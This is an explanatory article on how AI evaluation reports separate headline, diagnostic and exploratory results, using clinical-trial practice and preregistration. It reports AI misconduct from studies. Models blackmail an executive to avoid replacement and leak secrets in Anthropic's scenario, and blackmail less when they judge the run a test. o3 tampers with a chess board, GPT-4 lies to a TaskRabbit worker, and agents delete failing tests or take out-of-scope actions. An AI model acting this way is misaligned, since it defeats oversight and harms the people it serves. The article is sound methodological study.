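# Headline, diagnostic and exploratory results in AI evaluation reports, and how changes to the plan are recorded

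## What are headline, diagnostic and exploratory results?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Evaluators usually run such a test more than once, with different prompts, tools, scoring rules and safety settings, and then publish a handful of numbers. The labels headline, diagnostic and exploratory classify those numbers by what the evaluators had fixed before they saw results, and therefore by what each number can support. The *headline metric* is the result on which a report's main claim rests, and the evaluators define it before they see the data. A *diagnostic variant* is a planned change to one element, such as the scoring method or a safeguard setting, which they run to explain or check the headline result, not to replace it. An *exploratory arm* is a test condition whose selection, design or analysis was still undecided when relevant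 results came in, or one that the evaluators declared from the start to be a search for hypotheses.

The labels are descriptive and not an official AI standard. Among established terms, they are closest to the primary, secondary and exploratory endpoints of clinical trials. An endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in each patient, such as death or blood pressure.

### From a model to a number

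Every score depends on five components: the model, the harness, the tasks, the scorer and the aggregation rule. The model is a particular version run at particular settings. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools and manages its context (the text it can take into account at any moment). The scorer may be a program, a person with a marking guide or a second language model acting as judge. The aggregation rule turns many scored runs into one figure.

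Competent people can disagree about all five, including the prompts. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends the same scoring criteria for every model but lets evaluators choose how to obtain the answers. They can hold prompts and settings constant for a clean comparison. Or they can adjust them to each model, which is called elicitation, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could do with a better one. The guide mainly covers automated tests of capability. It excludes tests of a model's propensities and only briefly discusses tests of agents (models that act over many steps with tools).

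Aggregation can change a result even more. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department, contrasts performance in a single trial with performance when users rephrase the same question hundreds of times to get the answer they want. If a model gives a forbidden answer in 1% of attempts, the probability that it gives one at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and both figures are correct. ISED also warns that a language model used to count refusals may misclassify them systematically, so it asks evaluators to disclose that model's version and prompt.

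Even with only two defensible options for each of the five components, an evaluator could honestly report any of 32 different numbers, and the more numbers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one looks striking by chance. The usual error bar does not account for these choices. In ISED's illustration, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That is the range to expect from a different set of similar questions with the same harness and judge.

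### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company plans to release an AI agent, and evaluators want to know how often it acts outside its authorised scope, for instance by using an account it has no permission to use for the task. They write 200 scenarios and run each once. Before the first run, they fix the headline metric as the share of scenarios in which the agent, at deployment settings, takes at least one out-of-scope action, as judged by a scorer named in the plan.

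The agent oversteps in 6 scenarios, or 3.0%. For the uncertainty the evaluators use the Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly when counts are small. With an observed share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which for p = 0.03 and n = 200 gives 1.4% to 6.4%.

| Result | Label | Violations | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
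|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment settings, first scorer | Headline | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Same transcripts, second scorer | Diagnostic | 9 of 200 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| Safeguards off | Diagnostic | 22 of 200 | 11.0% | 7.4% to 16.1% |
| Pressure, rung 1 | Exploratory | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Pressure, rung 2 | Exploratory | 10 of 200 | 5.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Pressure, rung 3 | Exploratory | 24 of 200 | 12.0% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
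| Pressure, rung 4 | Exploratory | 60 of 200 | 30.0% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| Pressure, rung 5 | Exploratory | 92 of 200 | 46.0% | 39.2% to 52.9% |

The headline result supports a claim about the product, namely that the agent oversteps about 3% of the time in scenarios like these, at the settings customers will get.

The diagnostic variants help interpret that 3%. Both scorers read the same transcripts, so the gap between six and nine comes from the scoring alone, not from chance variation in the agent's behaviour. Someone will have to read the disputed transcripts to find out which scorer is right. The run with safeguards off suggests that the safeguards prevent much of what the agent would otherwise do. The product's rate is not 11%, because the company is not releasing the agent without safeguards.

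A rung is one step in an ordered series of conditions. Here, each rung puts the agent under more pressure than the last, for example with a tighter deadline or an obstacle on the permitted route. The evaluators did not know what kind of pressure would matter, so they declared the whole series exploratory from the start. It produced the hypothesis that violations rise steeply with pressure, which a new test could then try to confirm.

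### Where the ranking comes from

Clinical researchers had too many possible results to choose from long before AI evaluators did. A trial of a heart drug can count deaths, second heart attacks and days in hospital, in all patients or in any subgroup. In *When I use a word outcomes primary and secondary*, Aronson (2019) found tr“primary” and “secondary” outcomes distinguished as early as 1985, though some trials that reported later must have made the split before then.

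He also describes ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *The Lancet* accepted the paper on condition that the researchers add subgroup analyses. Richard Peto, one of the researchers, objected but eventually agreed, and included an analysis by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra and strikingly beneficial for everybody else. Although the data were real and the trial was large, doctors should not use this result to decide who gets aspirin.

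Regulators later put the ranking in writing. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules. It recommends that a trial generally have only one primary variable, the one that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main objective, and that researchers normally use it to calculate the sample size. The protocol should also define this variable exactly. "Mortality" alone is inadequate, because it could mean comparing the share of patients alive on a fixed date or the whole distribution of survival times. "Rate of out-of-scope actions" is inadequate for the same reason, since it can also be calculated in more than one way.

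FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) divides endpoints into primary, secondary and exploratory. Primary endpoints establish that the drug works. Secondary endpoints support that finding or demonstrate additional effects, and researchers can test them formally once they have shown an effect on the primary endpoint. Missing a secondary endpoint "does not doom a candidate treatment", according to FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*. All other endpoints are exploratory, and FDA asks for no statistical correction for these because sponsors generally draw no conclusions from them.

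Clinical trial researchers largely follow this scheme for primary outcomes, but less consistently for secondary and exploratory ones. Pocock, Rossello and colleagues (2021), in *Strategies for Reporting of Primary and Secondary Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials*, surveyed the 84 cardiovascular trials that three leading medical journals published in 2019. Seventy-five trials had one primary outcome and nine had two, and in 60 of the 84 articles the conclusions covered only primary outcomes. In 63 trials, the researchers listed secondary outcomes without formally correcting for multiple testing, and Pocock and colleagues often could not tell which of these outcomes were important to the design and which were exploratory.

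### How far the comparison holds

The headline metric corresponds well enough to the primary endpoint, and an exploratory arm to an exploratory endpoint, but a diagnostic is a weaker match for a secondary endpoint. A secondary endpoint usually measures another outcome. In FDA's example, a cardiovascular drug trial has hospitalisation for heart failure as its primary endpoint and survival as a secondary one. If the drug also improves survival, the sponsor can claim a second benefit. The second scorer in the invented example looks for the same violations in the same transcripts as the first, and its count of nine matters only for judging how far to trust the count of six.

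Clinical trials have closer equivalents of the diagnostic variant, under other names. FDA calls an analysis "descriptive" when it explains an effect the trial has already demonstrated, such as how soon the effect sets in or how it differs between subgroups. A drug's label may include such analyses, but without p-values or wording that implies statistical rigour. The second scorer is closer still to a sensitivity analysis. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the 1998 guideline, uses that term for a further analysis of the same target under different assumptions. FDA advises against changing several aspects of an analysis at once, because it is then hard to tell which one caused a difference. A diagnostic variant changes only one element for the same reason.

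Turning the safeguards off, however, changes the system under test, so the result of 22 of 200 estimates a different quantity and cannot count as a sensitivity analysis of the headline result.

### The estimand

A number's *estimand* is the exact quantity it estimates. The E9(R1) addendum, which ICH adopted in November 2019, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that answers a trial's clinical question. *Are estimands being correctly used?*, a review of UK research protocols, lists five attributes that researchers must define. They apply to the invented example as follows.

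| Attribute | In a clinical trial | In the invented AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment condition | The drug and its comparator | This model version, in this harness, with safeguards on |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | The kind of task that the 200 scenarios represent |
| Endpoint | What researchers measure in each patient | Whether the agent takes at least one out-of-scope action |
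| Population-level summary | For example, a difference between average scores | The share of scenarios with a violation, one run each |
| Intercurrent events | How to treat a patient who stops taking the drug | How to treat a run in which the agent refuses the task |

A trial estimand normally compares two treatments, whereas the headline result here is a plain rate with no comparison. This is not a major obstacle, because FDA considers the principles applicable to single-arm trials too.

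AI evaluators have their own term, "measurement construct", which is looser than "estimand". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Two teams could agree on that construct and still choose different harnesses, safeguards and summaries, which an estimand also specifies.

The fifth attribute concerns intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect either what a measurement means or whether it exists. Patients stop taking drugs in ordinary practice as well as in trials, so researchers have to decide what stopping means for their question rather than treat it as a nuisance. An agent's refusal is similar, since deployed agents also refuse some tasks. But a server failure that wipes out a run gives no information about the agent, and the lost run is missing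 data.

Suppose the agent had refused 20 of the 200 tasks outright. If refusals count as part of how the product behaves, which the addendum calls the treatment policy strategy, the six violations are 3.0% of 200. Among the tasks the agent attempted, they are 3.3% of 180. The gap is small here, but the second calculation is unreliable for comparing two conditions. With safeguards off, the agent would probably refuse fewer tasks, or different ones, so a comparison of attempted tasks would cover different scenarios in each condition. FDA warns of the same mistake with patients who stop treatment.

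The estimand also shows what each row of the example changes. Turning safeguards off changes the first attribute, and the pressure ladder changes the situations that the agent faces. Using the second scorer keeps the estimand the same only if the plan defines the endpoint as a real violation. If the evaluators had defined it as "a violation according to the first scorer", the second scorer would be measuring a different endpoint.

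### When a choice was made, and how good the result is

The 1998 guideline defines a confirmatory trial as one in which researchers state their hypotheses in advance and then evaluate them. In an exploratory trial, they may let the data guide the choice of hypothesis. The FDA accepts that one trial can have both confirmatory and exploratory parts, provided the protocol marks which are which. Exploratory trials cannot be the formal proof that a drug works, but they may add to the total evidence.

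This distinction depends on when somebody made a choice, not on the quality of the result. The invented headline result could still be poor. Its scorer might miss violations inside long scripts, or the 200 scenarios might not resemble anything customers do, and writing the metric down in advance would fix neither problem. The fifth rung's 46% is a good measurement of a condition that the evaluators went looking for, and its interval of 39.2% to 52.9% lies so far above the headline's that chance is not a serious explanation for the difference.

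A result's place in the plan can also limit what researchers can claim from it, even when the data are strong. Pocock and colleagues describe the DECLARE trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, which had two co-primary outcomes. The researchers could formally test the secondary outcomes only if both co-primary outcomes succeeded, and one failed, with a p-value of 0.17. The first secondary outcome, a combined measure of kidney damage, had a hazard ratio of 0.76 (roughly a quarter less risk at any given time) with an interval of 0.67 to 0.87. Because of the failed co-primary outcome, neither the journal nor the FDA allowed a formal claim of kidney benefit.

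FDA recommends that trial reports state, for each analysis, whether researchers specified it in advance, introduced it while the trial was still blinded (before they knew which patients had received which treatment) or performed it afterwards. AI evaluations often aren't blinded, and the nearest equivalent to unblinding is probably the moment when a team member first looks at transcripts or scores.

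## How does mixing them mislead readers?

The invented agent overstepped its authorised scope in 3.0% of scenarios at deployment settings and in 46.0% on the hardest rung of the pressure ladder. Both figures are correct, but readers get a wrong idea of the agent when somebody averages results from different conditions, picks one result after seeing them all, or repeats a result without stating the condition that produced it.

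### Pooling

If the evaluators add the five rungs to the headline result, they get 196 violations in 1,200 runs, or 16.3%. If they leave out the two harshest rungs, they get 44 in 800, or 5.5%. Both rates are calculated correctly for the same agent, but they estimate different quantities. Each is the agent's violation rate over a particular mixture of situations, and whoever chooses the arms decides that mixture.

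A pooled rate is a weighted average,

pooled rate = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ),

where pᵢ is the rate in arm i and nᵢ is the number of runs in that arm. The number of runs often depends on the budget, or on which arm caught somebody's interest. Suppose the evaluators find the fifth rung intriguing and run it 1,000 times instead of 200. Even if its rate stays at 46%, the pooled rate climbs from 16.3% to 28.2%.

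Pooling also makes a result look more certain than it is. The 95% Wilson interval is 14.3% to 18.5% for 196 of 1,200, and 4.1% to 7.3% for 44 of 800. Both intervals are narrower than the headline's, and the two do not overlap. Each covers only the chance variation within its own mixture, and no customer will use the agent in either mixture.

Mixing results can reverse a comparison between products. Suppose a second agent violates its scope twice as often as the first at deployment settings and on each of the first three rungs, and its evaluators stop there. Its pooled rate is 88 of 800, or 11.0%. The first agent's pooled rate across all six arms is 16.3%, so it looks worse, although it did better in every condition that both agents faced.

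Averaging across conditions is fine when the weights reflect how often each condition occurs in actual use. If the company knew that 90% of customers' tasks resembled the headline scenarios and 10% resembled rung 3, a rate of 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9% would be a sensible estimate for the product. The evaluators would need to justify those weights with usage data and choose them before seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick weights to get a convenient answer.

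Evaluators can pool different outcomes as well as different conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether AI models cheat at chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which is plainly cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A count of hacks under that definition combines tampering with moves that may simply be bad.

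### Choosing after the results are in

Suppose evaluators try ten wordings of a prompt, with 200 runs each, and the wording has no effect, so the true violation rate is 20% for all ten. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Among ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest 1.54 below. The evaluators should therefore expect their lowest observed rate to be near 15.6% and their highest near 24.4%.

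Someone who reports only the lowest rate will seem to have found a prompt that prevents more than a fifth of violations, but the expected rate for that prompt on a fresh set of runs is still 20%.

Ordinary error bars do little to reveal this. For one prompt that the evaluators chose in advance, a 95% interval lies wholly below the true rate about 2.5% of the time. For the lowest-scoring of ten prompts, the chance is about 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or roughly one in five. Similarly, if there is no real effect, ten independent significance tests at the 5% level produce at least one "significant" finding with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests that share transcripts are usually not independent, which tends to lower the figure. Statisticians can correct for this only if they know how many tests were run, which a selective report leaves out.

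AI evaluators can select many things besides the prompt. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways of producing misleading results short of outright fraud. It uses "hacking" for choosing a shared experimental setting after seeing results and then reporting only the favourable choices. One example is the choice of harness. Llama-65B, an early Meta model, scored about 30% lower on a popular multiple-choice exam under one widely used harness than under two others, because of very small differences in how the harnesses formatted the questions. An evaluator who tried all three and kept the best result could report a much higher score without changing the model. Choosing the best prompting strategy after seeing results can add around 10 percentage points on hard tasks.

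Testing models under different settings can also bias a comparison. Leech and colleagues note that when Google launched Gemini, it compared Gemini's score from a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote.

Leech and colleagues show that these things can happen, but say they have not measured how often. They also consider full disclosure, which in theory would nearly solve the problem. But supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages, and one of the subtler practices they describe is putting the best result in the main table and the other variations in an appendix.

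### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented argument about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found that some developers were privately testing many unreleased variants. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer could then publish only its best variant's score.

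"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows that if a developer submits two or more variants whose scores contain some random error, the expected value of the highest score exceeds that of a single submission. To see this on Chatbot Arena, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

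LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it hardly answers the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

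LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, and LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough check gives a figure closer to LMArena's. A margin of error of 21 points implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies should gain about 16 points. That is far less than 100, but it could still change a model's rank, since four models fell within a 17-point gap in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, as several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

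Some of the gain from picking the best variant may be genuine, since variants differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. It also says that any developer may test privately under a policy it published in March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for models the developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the most interesting point, that the losing scores stay hidden. LMArena did plan to label a released model's score "provisional" until users had cast another 2,000 votes if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

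### When the options really do differ

Collecting new votes on Chatbot Arena is a good way to correct a lucky score, because the score then moves back towards its true value. More data will not help if the options have different true values and the evaluator reports only the convenient options.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates this with anchoring, the tendency to let a number one has just seen influence an unrelated estimate. It is among the most reliable findings about human judgement, and she asked whether language models show it as well. She varied:

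- the model (nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families)
- the system prompt (a human-like persona, an incentive or none)
- the distance of the anchor from a plausible answer (high, medium or low)
- the way the anchor reached the model (three methods)
- the question (five)
- the treatment of outliers (include or exclude)

These choices combine to make 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. She calculated an anchoring index for each, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and each report would be accurate but incomplete. They could also select three models from different families that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

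Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models are prone to anchoring. The range probably exaggerates the freedom a careful researcher would have. Each specification uses a single question, and few people would trust a study of anchoring that asked only one. Averaging over the five questions would leave 486 specifications, most likely with a narrower spread. A range also depends on its most extreme members, so it gives little information about how common a negative result was.

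She argues more generally that running another condition with human participants takes money, recruitment and ethical approval, so nobody tries 2,430 of them. With an AI agent, an extra condition takes seconds and costs pennies, and abandoned attempts don't appear in the published paper.

### Losing the conditions

"The agent violates its scope up to 46% of the time" is true of the invented example, but if someone drops "up to", the sentence overstates the rate at deployment settings by a factor of fifteen.

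This also happens with ordinary performance figures. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica observes that reported results in machine learning are often close to the best case, while readers take them for what they should expect. Her example is a model that predicts how often people will share a social media post. If the task is to predict whether a post will be shared at least ten times, accuracy can approach 100%, because few posts reach ten shares and guessing "no" is nearly always right. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. The statement that "the model predicts sharing with almost perfect accuracy" omits the ten-share threshold that made the task easy.

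In safety research, results reported as "up to" some figure can also mislead. The maximum tends to rise as researchers try more conditions, and it rises faster if they adjust each new condition based on the last. Two developers who both report "up to 40%" may have put very different amounts of effort into the search, so their figures are not comparable unless both say how hard they searched.

Anecdotes are the results most easily repeated without the conditions that produced them. Summerfield and colleagues recall a widely repeated story from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and falsely told him it was blind. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model could not. OpenAI isn't obviously to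 blame, since it is hard to predict which detail of a long document newspapers will report.

### The blackmail study

A more substantial example is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers each play Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to replace it that day and is having an affair. The evaluators counted how often the agent tried to blackmail him.

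Anthropic's researchers built the scenario by repeatedly revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, working with two of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. They also wrote the emails to rule out alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who might replace Kyle agreed with him. They wanted misbehaviour to fall into one category that they could count and compare across models.

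The rates depended heavily on the condition, as the results for Claude Opus 4 show.

| Behaviour | Condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | No threat of replacement, no conflict of goals | 0% |
| Blackmail | Threat only | 86% |
| Blackmail | Threat and conflict | 96% |
| Blackmail | Threat and conflict, with an instruction against it | 37% |
| Leaking secrets | No threat, no conflict | 0% |
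| Leaking secrets | Conflict only; goal: put ethical principles first | 2% |
| Leaking secrets | Conflict only; goal: serve American interests | 57% |
| Leaking secrets | Conflict only; goal: individual autonomy | 84% |

The first three rows average 61%, but the model did not blackmail at that rate in any condition Anthropic tested. The last three rows differ only in the goal and the company's opposing agenda, yet their rates range from 2% to 84%.

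The blackmail rate varied as much between models as between conditions. With both a threat and a conflict, it was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o, 9% for Qwen3-235B and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%.

In another test, Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model said the situation was real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Its overall blackmail rate with the notice must therefore have been between 16% and 30%, compared with 86% or more without it. Anyone who quotes only the 55.1% is describing a subset of runs defined by the model's own statements. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning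 may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Anthropic included the main caveats in the article. It said that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, that the scenarios were artificial, and that models preferred ethical options when they had any. It also warned that it had searched for prompts that worked on Claude but not for ones that worked on other developers' models. A ranking of the 16 models by blackmail rate is therefore unfair to Claude, which a reader who saw only the chart would not guess.

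The presentation was less careful than the caveats. The first chart in the article shows blackmail rates for five popular models, the lowest at 79%. The full chart, further down, includes five models at 51% or less. VentureBeat's headline then gave a blackmail rate of "up to 96%", and a caption gave the range as 65% to 96%. The caption mentioned that the models faced a conflict of goals, but its range fits only 11 of the 16 models. A reader could not learn from the headline or caption that one model never blackmailed anybody with that prompt, or that every model's blackmail rate was zero when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

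### How much the critics are right about

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute use the blackmail study in a wider critique of research on scheming, by which they mean AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers wrote down impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

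In their view, the blackmail scenario prompts the models in a similar way. It shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but it provides relatively little evidence of their propensity to do so or how common the behaviour would be in ordinary use, because nobody knows what the models would have done in a less contrived situation. That seems right. A hundred runs are enough to estimate Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate at between about 90% and 98% for that exact prompt, but the estimate doesn't apply to other situations.

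Two of their broader complaints fit this study less well. The first is that scheming research often lacks control conditions. Anthropic did run controls, and no model blackmailed anyone or leaked secrets in them, apart from one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. Threats and goal conflicts therefore made a difference. The second complaint is that apparent scheming may be plain instruction-following, as when researchers tell a model to pursue a goal and then give it only a harmful way to do so. This is plausible for GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when Anthropic removed the assigned goal and the conflict. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only to 86%, so an explicit goal can't fully explain that model's blackmail.

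The search for effective prompts doesn't fully explain the high blackmail rates. Anthropic tuned the prompts on two models, so the other 14 are something like a fresh sample, and most of them also blackmailed at high rates. The finding that many models will blackmail when cornered looks solid, even though the 96% figure doesn't show how they behave in everyday use.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that a single bad case is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. They agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but argue that researchers must still find out whether the behaviour recurs, and should not judge evidence more generously because the stakes are high. They also accept that the speed of AI development sometimes justifies releasing rough findings early. The disagreement is easier to settle if one separates whether a model can blackmail somebody from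 how often it does. Researchers can show that it can by searching as hard as they like and reporting the worst case, but to estimate how often it does, they need a sample of situations that they did not select for producing blackmail.

### Errors in both directions

Most of the practices that Leech and colleagues list make a model look better, which usually means a higher score on a capability test but often a lower one on a safety test. A harness that lowers a model's score by 30% makes the model look weak on a general knowledge exam, but on a test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack it gives false reassurance. Researchers who want to draw attention to a danger are tempted to make the model look more dangerous, and so are journalists.

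Each error can therefore hide a risk as easily as inflate it. In the invented agent example, a company could add 2,000 trivial scenarios in which no violation occurs, lowering the headline result from 6 of 200 (3%) to 6 of 2,200 (0.3%). It could report that the agent overstepped in only 2.0% of scenarios "under pressure" without saying that the figure comes from the mildest level of pressure. If it tested ten equivalent prompts with a true rate of 20%, it could report the one that measured 15.6%, while a critic with the same data could report the one that measured 24.4%.

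The scorer can fail in both directions too. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two failures that its authors found only by reading the transcripts by hand. They concluded that the choice of behaviour to detect determines the evaluators' findings.

The blackmail study could lead to both mistakes. A developer could report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed nobody in the control condition and add that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only 3.7%, assuming 100 runs as in the main tests. A newspaper could instead report the 96% blackmail rate from the harshest condition. Anthropic did not sample ordinary office work, so the study does not measure how often the model would blackmail somebody there.

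## How is a headline metric fixed in advance?

Evaluators fix the headline metric in a written plan so that nobody can choose a more convenient one after seeing the results. Once they freeze the plan, they may change it only through a dated amendment that gives a reason. If they also file the plan where others can check the filing date, they have preregistered it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice in its July 2026 guidance. Preregistration here means that evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model they will test. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers is a good check on a plan, because if a metric is vague, nobody will know how to fill in its blank.

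### What the plan settles

The plan starts with the decision that the result will inform. The Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer that mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates needs a different metric from one that mainly wants to filter out weak ones. In the invented example, suppose the company is deciding whether to release its agent with its current permissions or to have a person approve each use of an account. That decision calls for a test at the settings customers will get and a threshold, meaning a result at which the company would choose differently.

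The next step is to define the estimand, the quantity the metric is meant to estimate. Evaluators often don't specify whether they want to measure performance on the tasks in the test or on a wider set of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. According to a summary in the trade publication Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is an estimate of performance on the broader population of similar questions.

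The interval method depends on this choice. If the company cares about customers' tasks in general, its uncertainty includes the chance involved in which 200 scenarios the evaluators wrote. Running each scenario five times would produce 1,000 transcripts but still only 200 scenarios, and treating the runs as 1,000 independent observations would usually make the interval too narrow. Keller and colleagues use mixed models, which are statistical models that can separate differences between questions from chance variation in the answers. With one run per scenario, the simpler Wilson interval is adequate.

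The plan must then identify the exact system under test. In her template for preregistered studies, Vaccaro asks for identifiers such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4". For a model that evaluators access over the internet, she also asks for the access date, since a provider can change the model without changing its name. For a model they run themselves, she asks for the exact file and any quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory). The Network warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

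The plan should also specify the harness in advance, including the verbatim prompts, the tools and the limits on time and text. These limits affect the score, and, as Vaccaro points out, an agent with higher limits may also adopt a different strategy. An evaluator who raises them partway through is therefore testing a somewhat different agent. The plan also states whether safeguards are on.

Listing the tasks is safer than describing them, because evaluators can reinterpret a description after seeing which scenarios gave awkward results. For the scorer, Vaccaro's template covers the judge model's version, its prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or a judge refuses to answer. The Network adds that evaluators should check an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample. They should do this before freezing the plan, because if they later find that the judge is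 unreliable, they will have to either report a bad headline result or amend the plan.

The 
method used to aggregate repeated attempts can greatly change the result, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any task in a test on each attempt, and evaluators allow five independent attempts per task. The mean success rate is 10%. Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a task counts only when a majority of the attempts succeed, the rate is 0.9%. The mean describes what a user gets from a single request. Pass@5 fits an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, while the majority rule fits a product that selects its answer by majority vote among several outputs. The Network suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

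### Refusals, timeouts, crashes and cheating

Some runs do not end in an ordinary answer, and evaluators who have no rule for them will make one up while looking at the results. Vaccaro lists four ways of handling a refusal (exclude it, retry it, fill in an estimated value or give it its own category) and warns that it is easy to choose among them afterwards to get a better result.

| Event | Some possible rules | Rule for the invented agent |
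|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Drop the run, ask again, or count it as no violation | Count it as no violation, since customers' agents will refuse tasks too |
| Timeout | Drop the run, extend the limit, or score what exists | Score everything up to the limit, since an agent can overstep early and then run out of time |
| Crash | Drop the run, repeat it, or count it against the agent | Repeat it if the infrastructure failed; score it if the agent caused the crash |
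| Cheating | Count it as a success or a failure, drop it, or repair the task and repeat it | Count tampering with the test as a violation |

The right rule for scoring refusals depends on the decision the result will inform. In a test of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, a refusal is little evidence of what the model knows, so counting refusals as failures would measure the product's safeguards together with the model's knowledge. Evaluators might legitimately adjust the prompts to reduce refusals, provided they do so before the final run.

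A retry rule has to apply to every run of the same kind. If evaluators repeat runs that "looked like a glitch", and violations look like glitches more often than clean runs do, the measured violation rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. The safest trigger for a retry is an infrastructure error code, because evaluators can see it without reading the transcript.

Cheating is harder because evaluators have to detect it first. The Network mentions models that search for benchmark answers online, remove tests that their code would fail, or find solution files left in the environment. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old transcripts for such behaviour. Elsewhere NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes in the tasks and state clear rules in the prompts. Clear rules also matter for scoring, because without them it is debatable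 whether looking up an answer was cheating.

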